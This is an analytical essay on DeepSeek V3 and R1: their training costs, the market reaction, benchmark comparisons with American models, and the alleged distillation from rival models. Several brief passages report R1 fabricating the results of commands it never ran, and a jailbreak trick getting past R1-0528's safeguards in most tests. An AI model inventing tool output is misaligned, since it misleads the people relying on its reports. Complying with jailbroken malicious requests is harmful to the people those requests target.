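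*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in Interconnects, a newsletter by a developer of open models, suggests that the pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $11 million to $22 million. This is an experienced person's guess, not based on data from DeepSeek. The newsletter author's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release, and an account like DeepSeek's would include only one of them.

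Better evidence comes from two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The disclosures included what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of about $5 billion. If DeepSeek's share was in this range, the $5.86 million for R1 and its base model would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million in research and development computing. The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models.

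Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company that can learn this from the leader should be able to skip much of the expense, as Liang said of replication in 2023. Followers should then spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is mixed. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research computing on other work, and neither was at the frontier.

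The figure for V3 also counts only rent for the chips, which is far less than their purchase price. Interconnects puts the market price of an H100 at about $30,000, so 2,048 of them would cost $61 million, about eleven times the V3 figure. Counting only rent is fair, because DeepSeek still had the chips after V3's two months of training. But a company still has to own the chips or find someone who will rent them out.

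Staff pay is a further cost. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay. At those rates, the V3 team would cost $14 million to $28 million a year, which is more than the training run cost. Senior staff presumably earn more than junior researchers. DeepSeek has not said how much it spent collecting and cleaning its training text.

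Another run like V3's would cost about $6 million for a company that already has the chips, the staff, the data and a tested design. DeepSeek had all of these in late 2024, after several years of buying chips and a year of publishing models. A newcomer would first need to pay for most of them.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies the chip industry. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 31 January 2025) put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It compared the $6 million training figure to a single line in a product's bill of materials.

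The $1.6 billion estimate is based on a count of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a slower chip made for China. That works out to about $32,000 per chip, a plausible price if it includes the rest of the server. But they give little support for the count, which they introduce with "we believe", and they refer to a paid product for the details. They put the H800s and H100s at about 10,000 each, so the other 30,000 would have to be H20s, and they say only that DeepSeek had ordered many of those.

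High-Flyer shared the chips and used some for trading, so DeepSeek's part of the cost must be smaller. The article also doesn't give the period that the $944 million covers. Its firmest claim is that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

Patel and colleagues also inferred, from the lack of compute figures in the first R1 paper, that the true amount would reveal a larger stock of chips. They stressed the compute needed to generate training examples. This inference has not held up well, because DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for R1 and only 5,000 GPU hours to generate those examples. If that report is accurate, R1 is not evidence of a large hidden stock.

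Other estimates of DeepSeek's spending rely partly on SemiAnalysis's chip count, so they provide little independent confirmation. Amodei wrote that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost about $1 billion, and that DeepSeek's total spending was therefore not vastly different from that of American AI companies. He took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis's reporting and said he could not be certain of it. Interconnects guessed that a year of operations cost DeepSeek around $500 million, and it also cites an estimate by Patel of SemiAnalysis for the upper end of the chip stock.

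SemiAnalysis's estimate and DeepSeek's $5.576 million could both be right, because the first covers what DeepSeek had built up over years and the second covers only the brief use of a fraction of it. Fifty thousand chips supply 438 million GPU hours in a year, and training V3 took 2.8 million, or about 0.6%. A company with a tenth of those chips would have needed only 6% of its annual capacity.

### American models on the same basis

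Comparing V3's $6 million with an American company's billions sets the cost of one training run against a company's whole budget. A fair comparison uses the final training run for both. Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case because Meta published its GPU hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama's 30.84 million hours on H100s with V3's 2.788 million on H800s. V3 did as well or better in tests with about one eleventh of the GPU hours.

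They treat this factor of 11 as a rough measure of V3's greater efficiency, but warn that the chips and training data differed. Most of the efficiency gain probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, since Llama needs about ten times as many operations per token and both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of the gap between DeepSeek and companies that may already have been using such a design.

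The gap can look much larger in dollars than in GPU hours. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Llama figure is 30 times V3's $5.6 million, but Llama's training took only 11 times as many GPU hours. Stanford's estimate for Llama works out at about $5.50 per GPU hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2. At DeepSeek's rate, Llama's training would have cost $62 million. An H100 may well cost more to rent than an H800, but most of the difference in rates is probably due to accounting.

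OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish GPU hours. But Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that DeepSeek used for comparison, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger, more expensive model to make it. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much to train as V3. Amodei had an interest in playing down a rival's achievement, and he was arguing for stricter export controls in the same essay. But his figure is the only one from inside a leading company, and he had no other obvious reason to understate Sonnet's cost.

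The natural comparison for R1 is o1. Epoch AI's 2026 article estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that o1 took ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. It calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little computation.

### The trend of falling costs

Amodei's main argument was that V3 was about as cheap to train as one should have expected. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year as methods and chips improve, and he guessed that it falls by a factor of about 4. By his account, V3 came 7 to 10 months after the American models it approached, so it should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by an amount equivalent to a factor of 2 in cost. He therefore considered a model 8 times cheaper than Sonnet to be "on trend".

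The calculation can be repeated with other estimates of the trend. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ per year, the expected saving after $m$ months is

$$r^{\,m/12} \times q$$

where $q$ is the allowance for lower quality, 2 in Amodei's version and 1 for a model that is just as good. The best-known study of $r$ is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) has a similar estimate of about 3, derived from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The table applies these rates to a gap of ten months.

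| Assumed fall per year | Expected saving, equal quality | Expected saving, with Amodei's factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (Ho and colleagues, slow end) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues, central) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 5.3 times (Ho and colleagues, fast end) | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The actual saving was a factor of 5.4 if Sonnet cost $30 million. With the allowance for quality, V3 is close to the trend on the central estimates. Without it, V3 beat the trend by a factor of about two, or nearly four if Sonnet cost $50 million. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the factor of 2 he allowed for quality, which was a rough judgement and not the result of any test. V3 was impressive engineering, but even without that allowance the saving was far short of the hundredfold claimed in popular accounts.

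Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 was well ahead of the trend. Meta released that model five months before V3, and if costs fall by a factor of 4 per year, they should fall by a factor of only 1.8 in five months. The actual factor was 11. Whether V3 was "on trend" therefore depends on which American model it is compared with. Sonnet is the better choice for judging the distance to the frontier, because Anthropic was competing to have the best model while Meta had accepted a costly design. However, Sonnet's cost is known only from a phrase, not a precise figure.

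A single number makes the trend look more certain than it is. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is not quite the same as how useful they are. They also estimate only the savings in compute, whereas Amodei's guess includes better hardware, though this probably matters little here because V3's chips were of the same generation as the H100. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the gains were much smaller at low levels of compute and came in jumps. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. If progress is that uneven, we have no reason to expect the average saving in any particular ten months.

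More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, and possibly ten times or more. Changing some of the statistical assumptions can shift the result by nearly a factor of ten, and much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level on a combined test index. Its headline figure of 60 times per year is a weighted average, with weights chosen by the author. At that rate, V3 would have used far more compute than the trend predicts. However, an estimate based on the most efficient models of recent years is a poor standard for judging whether one of those models was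 exceptional.

The falling cost helps any follower willing to wait. At Amodei's rate, a model that costs a leader $100 million would cost a follower about $25 million a year later and $6 million after two years, and the follower would need no special skill beyond keeping up with the field. But the leader gets the same savings and can put them into a better model. Amodei predicted that American companies would soon do this, applying DeepSeek's improvements in training runs costing billions.

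### How investors read the figure

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The reasoning, as Taboga reconstructs it from market commentary, was that if a company could train a near-frontier model for a few million dollars, the AI industry would need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. DeepSeek's low prices supported this reasoning. It charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

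Neither number supported that conclusion very well. V3's training cost had been public for a month by then, in a report that also explained what it excluded. Epoch AI thought most of the price difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also noted that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 at an even lower price without alarming the markets.

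Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the reaction with that to Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's test results were close to those of the best American models. Moonshot didn't claim that training had been unusually cheap, and it charged $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of one leading American model. The table gives some of the price changes Taboga reports, from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026. Zhipu AI is another name for Z.ai, and neither it nor MiniMax was listed yet in January 2025.

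| | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI requires, and Kimi K3 as news that another supplier was offering frontier models at the going price. The Kimi K3 news was worst for Chinese companies selling similar models. Meta's small gain in January 2025 fits this interpretation, since cheaper training would benefit a company that buys huge quantities of chips.

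Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. They are raw price movements over windows he chose with the help of market commentary. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a general fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. These events could have made the reactions to the releases look larger or smaller than they were. With only two episodes, the comparison can make the explanation more plausible but can't confirm it. Nvidia's 17% fall is the strongest evidence in the comparison because it was much larger than the fall in the wider market.

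### What happened to spending

Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, which suggests that investors were wrong about the demand for chips. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use rose from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. AI developers also kept raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI's summary of its recent findings, *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

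Amodei had predicted something like this in January 2025. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend all the savings, and more, on training better models, because better models are worth so much. Taboga describes the outcome as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total use of it. The figures don't prove that cheaper models caused the growth. Reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use many more tokens per request, and companies might have bought as many chips without DeepSeek. But the prediction that cheap training would reduce demand for chips was wrong over these eighteen months.

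A follower also needs chips after training, to run the model for its customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

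## How close the models came at release

The cost comparisons with Sonnet and o1 assume that DeepSeek's models were about as good as those two. DeepSeek published test results that support this, and other organisations ran their own tests over the following months. Together, the results put R1 level with o1 in competition mathematics and programming. It was well behind at recalling facts, and probably also at long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

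### DeepSeek's own scores

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for both R1 and o1 on ten tests. R1 scored higher on five and lower on the other five. The Codeforces figure is a rating like those used in chess, and the others are scores out of 100.

| Test | What the model has to do | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Solve hard high-school competition problems | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Solve easier competition problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
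| LiveCodeBench | Write short programs for recent contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Compete in programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Edit code in several programming languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | Answer general-knowledge questions in 57 subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 |
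| DROP | Answer questions about a passage of text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Recall short facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so R1's lead there is about a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts, length limits and numbers of attempts, any of which could move a score by a few points.

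The gaps on Aider and SimpleQA are harder to dismiss. On SimpleQA, R1 scored below even GPT-4o, which got 38.2. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, and DeepSeek attributes V3's low score on this test to its decision to devote more of the training text to Chinese knowledge. R1 beat GPT-4o on a Chinese version of the test, 63.7 to 58.7, so part of the SimpleQA gap reflects DeepSeek's choice of training text.

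For its V3 comparisons, DeepSeek tested the American models itself through their developer APIs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3 a score of 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0% and GPT-4o's 9.3%. V3 scored between the two on GPQA Diamond (59.1%, against 65.0% for Sonnet and 49.9% for GPT-4o) and on SWE-bench Verified (42.0%, against 50.8% and 38.8%). It scored below both on SimpleQA.

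DeepSeek credits part of V3's lead in mathematics to training examples from an internal R1-type model. For this comparison it also used the older May 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it used the August and November versions elsewhere in the same report. For Sonnet, it used the newer version, from October. V3 was clearly competitive with the general models of 2024, but Sonnet was better at fixing real software.

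### Whether the models had seen the questions

A model can do well on a public test because its training text included the questions or discussions of them, a problem called contamination. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by removing every text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution. It removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For R1's later training, it took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. But the text-matching filter misses reworded questions, and DeepSeek acknowledges that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated.

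V3's training text may also include the 2024 AIME problems, since students took the exam early that year and the text runs to July. The LiveCodeBench results are less likely to be affected because DeepSeek used only problems from August 2024 onwards.

The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1's score was about 5 points lower than on the 2024 exam, while o1's was a point higher. V3 dropped much further, from 39% to 22%, and GPT-4o rose from 9% to 13%. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek's models had seen some of the 2024 problems. However, the 2025 scores are out of only 15 problems, so R1's drop is less than one problem and V3's is between two and three. Even if contamination explained R1's whole drop, R1 would still be close to o1 and far ahead of any general model.

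METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes another check. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do by themselves, gave V3 the original GPQA Diamond questions, versions reworded by o1, and 18 questions that the test's makers had never published. A model that had memorised the answers should do worse on the last two sets. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions and about 10% better on the unpublished ones. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but there was no sign of memorisation.

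The published scores seem mostly genuine. As late as October 2026, Taboga judged R1 to have been broadly level with o1 in mathematics and science. But he relied on the scores published at release, so his judgement does not show how R1 compared on other kinds of work.

### Users' votes and long tasks

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the version of the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. DeepSeek reproduces this ranking in its paper, but the votes came from the public. They are good evidence that R1 was also strong outside examinations. They are weaker evidence about difficult work, because a user can easily tell which of two letters is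 better written but may not notice an error in a long program.

METR tested the models on more demanding tasks in programming, cyberattack and AI research, most of them private. It connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, see the results and continue. METR had also timed human experts on the tasks, and it used these times to calculate each model's *time horizon*, which is how long an expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

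METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) reported a time horizon of about 35 minutes for R1 and about 33 for V3. METR was surprised that R1's long reasoning helped so little. METR placed R1 slightly above o1-preview and much below the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June it published new figures based on a revised set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Range of uncertainty |
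|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9 | 4–18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 20 June 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 11–40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 22 October 2024 | 29 | 13–58 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 | 18–82 |
| **V3** | 26 December 2024 | 18 | 9–35 |
| **R1** | 20 January 2025 | 27 | 14–51 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 | 46–169 |
| **R1-0528** (updated R1) | 28 May 2025 | 31 | 13–64 |

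Two of the March findings look weaker in these figures. R1's time horizon is now about 50% longer than V3's and nearly the same as the October Sonnet's. R1's position between o1-preview and o1 is more stable, but the ranges overlap so much that even this is uncertain.

The gap was larger in AI research. METR tested the models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a model can make many attempts and keep the best. R1 took 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did in one hour. R1's result was comparable to a human expert's at the 28th percentile.

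METR's records of the runs help explain why a model so good at mathematics did poorly here. R1 sometimes made up the result of a command it had never run, and it often failed to debug its own code over several attempts. DeepSeek listed tool use as a weakness of R1, and R1's scores reflect how little reinforcement learning DeepSeek had done on software engineering. From V3 to R1, the LiveCodeBench score rose by 30 points, but SWE-bench Verified rose by only 7 and Aider by 4. R1's training had improved the skills that a program could check quickly, but many others had changed little.

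METR may have underestimated DeepSeek's models. It spent less than a week adapting its software to R1, and the adaptation noticeably improved the results, so more work might have improved them further. METR also tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, while its *Evaluation reports* lists its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. METR speculated that some basic training for this kind of work could raise R1's performance a good deal.

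### Turning scores into time

R1's observed lag depends on which American model it matched. If it matched the full o1, as DeepSeek's table suggests, the lag was 46 days, or 34 counting from 17 December, the date of the o1 version in that table. If it matched only o1-preview, as METR's first report suggests, the lag was 130 days.

DeepSeek began work on R1 before OpenAI released the full o1, so the 46 days between the two releases don't measure how long DeepSeek took to catch up. OpenAI also had a model that scored not far below R1 on the AIME by September at the latest, when it reported 74% for o1.

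DeepSeek looks further behind when R1 is compared with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April. METR measured a time horizon for o3 more than three times as long as R1's, though the version it tested may have differed from the one OpenAI had in December. Even so, comparing R1 with the models OpenAI had announced, and not only those it had released, would have shown that R1 had not caught up. R1-0528, which came out six weeks after o3's release, had not caught up either, at least on METR's tasks.

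Another way to turn scores into time is to find the date at which the leaders' trend passed the follower's score. In METR's June figures, the longest time horizon of any American model rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39.2 minutes for o1 in December 2024. This is 2.87 doublings in 632 days, or one doubling every 220 days. If a follower releases a model $d$ days after o1, and the model has a time horizon of $h$ minutes, the lag in days is

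$$d + 220 \times \log_2\frac{39.2}{h}$$

For R1, $d$ is 46 and $h$ is 26.9, which gives about 165 days, or 5.4 months. For V3, $d$ is 21 and $h$ is 18.5, which gives about 259 days, or 8.5 months.

These results are imprecise. Given METR's range for R1's time horizon, R1 could have been anywhere from a year behind the trend to a month ahead of it. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models attempted much the same tasks, and a task set that is unusually hard for one is likely to be hard for the others. The leaders also progressed in jumps. The trend reaches V3's level in April 2024, but no American model in METR's data did so until Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. V3 came 189 days after that release, or just over six months.

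Amodei's estimate that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older is reasonable, though slightly high for METR's general tasks. On RE-Bench, METR found V3 about as good as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier. METR summarized V3 as about six months behind and R1 as about seven.

| DeepSeek model | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Full o1, on DeepSeek's tests | 1.5 months |
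| R1 | o1-preview, on METR's tasks | 4.3 months |
| R1 | Trend in METR's time horizons | 5.4 months |
| R1 | METR's own summary | 7 months |
| V3 | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on METR's tasks | 6.2 months |
| V3 | Trend in METR's time horizons | 8.5 months |
| V3 | Amodei's estimate | 7–10 months |

R1 was closer to the frontier than V3 on most of these measures, even though it was built on the same base model and appeared less than a month later. This is probably because reasoning models were new, so there was less to catch up with, which is the reason Amodei gave for R1's low cost.

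### The American government's study

The United States government published the results of its own tests on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1.

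NIST's December 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* includes detailed scores for the same DeepSeek models. In the table, GPT-5 is from OpenAI and Opus 4 is from Anthropic. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and OTIS-AIME 2025 is a practice version of the AIME.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
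| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% |

The table is more useful for showing how the gap varied by subject than for judging how close R1 was at release, because GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics and was about level with it in science and general knowledge, but it was behind both American models in software engineering and hacking. METR had found the same strengths and weaknesses in R1. However, DeepSeek had narrowed the gap in software engineering considerably, as V3.1 solved more than twice as many of those tasks as R1.

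CAISI measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported. Both figures could be right, because the two tested the model differently. DeepSeek took it through fixed steps, such as locating the faulty code and writing a repair, while CAISI had it work as an agent and decide for itself what to do next, which R1 did badly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* says that CAISI's scores on this test also tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in instructions, software and the amount of text the model may produce.

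CAISI found that one American model was on average 35% cheaper than V3.1 across 13 tests, with similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. In March METR had found R1 5 to 28 times cheaper than American models of similar ability, depending on who hosted it. So DeepSeek's price advantage over the cheapest comparable American model had disappeared within months, although CAISI later found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

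CAISI is not a neutral judge. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and NIST lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among CAISI's duties. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also chose the tests and built some of them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the study left out DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week.

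The scores are more believable than Lutnick's summary of them. CAISI gave R1 a slightly higher score on GPQA Diamond than DeepSeek had, and it scored V3.1 above a leading American model in mathematics. DeepSeek's own results also support one of CAISI's harshest findings. CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In DeepSeek's tests with such tricks, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time without the filter the company uses in its online service, and 4% of the time with it. Anyone who downloads the model runs it without that filter unless they add their own.

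## How much came from the leaders, and how fast others copied DeepSeek

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics within months, partly because OpenAI had gone first. A follower can read a leader's research, learn from its announcements that something is possible, hire its staff, or train on its models' outputs. Nearly all the argument about DeepSeek is about the last method, called distillation. If most of R1's ability came from American models, the episode mainly shows how hard it is to protect a model that the public can query. If little of it did, DeepSeek showed that a follower can develop such abilities itself fairly quickly.

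### What going second saves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research problem has ten plausible solutions and each costs $1 million to test. In half of such problems exactly one solution works, and in the other half none does. A leader needs 5.5 tests on average to find the one that works, but for every success it also spends $10 million on a problem where none works, so each success costs $15.5 million on average. A follower that knows only which problems the leader has solved pays an average of $5.5 million per success. If it can also read how the leader solved them, it pays $1 million.

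After OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek knew that the problem had a solution but still had to find it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped. One used a second model to grade each step of a solution, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. The other was a tree search inspired by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which was difficult because a text can continue in a huge number of ways. DeepSeek doesn't claim that either approach is hopeless, but a company that read the paper could start with the method that had worked.

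Hiring from American companies seems to have mattered less. Liang said in his July 2024 interview that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad.

Distillation is another way to save effort. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss. It works so well partly because each example contains so much information. In R1-Zero's training, an answer thousands of tokens long received a single score, whereas a teacher's answer gives the student a correct next token to learn at every position. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is about covert, large-scale distillation of a competitor's.

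### DeepSeek's account of its data

DeepSeek wrote in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* that the pre-training text for V3's base model came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best material.

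The denial is plausible, because by 2024 people had posted chatbot answers all over the web, and any developer that collected web pages would have picked them up. But it covers only pre-training. According to the V3 report, DeepSeek's earlier model V2.5 wrote the fine-tuning examples for tasks such as creative writing and simple questions, and people checked them. DeepSeek reused some of these examples to train R1. It doesn't explain in either paper where V2.5 learned to write such answers.

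### What American companies and agencies have alleged

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it published no details. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work to train R1's successor, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). As evidence, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

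Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic based this on network addresses, request records and, in some cases, observations by other companies, and said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. DeepSeek had allegedly collected Claude's reasoning, used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and had it write acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions. In September, Anthropic reported much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

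| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

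The last stages of R1's training used about 800,000 fine-tuning examples, so 150,000 exchanges could have made a real difference to a model. The July figure is about 860,000 exchanges per day, more than R1's whole fine-tuning set. These exchanges may not all have become training examples, because Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of its own customers' requests.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk's report on their joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. The quantities in the advisory don't establish that distillation was so central. Ten billion tokens would be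 less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. They could supply most of the fine-tuning for a reasoning model, but they couldn't replace a base model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

DeepSeek did not immediately answer requests for comment on OpenAI's memo or on the advisory, and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* found no public reply from any of the three companies in February. China's Foreign Ministry did respond, telling the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral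 technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

None of these replies addresses the account records. But DeepSeek's competitors hold those records, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic, which supports export controls, also used its findings to argue that Chinese progress is no evidence against the controls.

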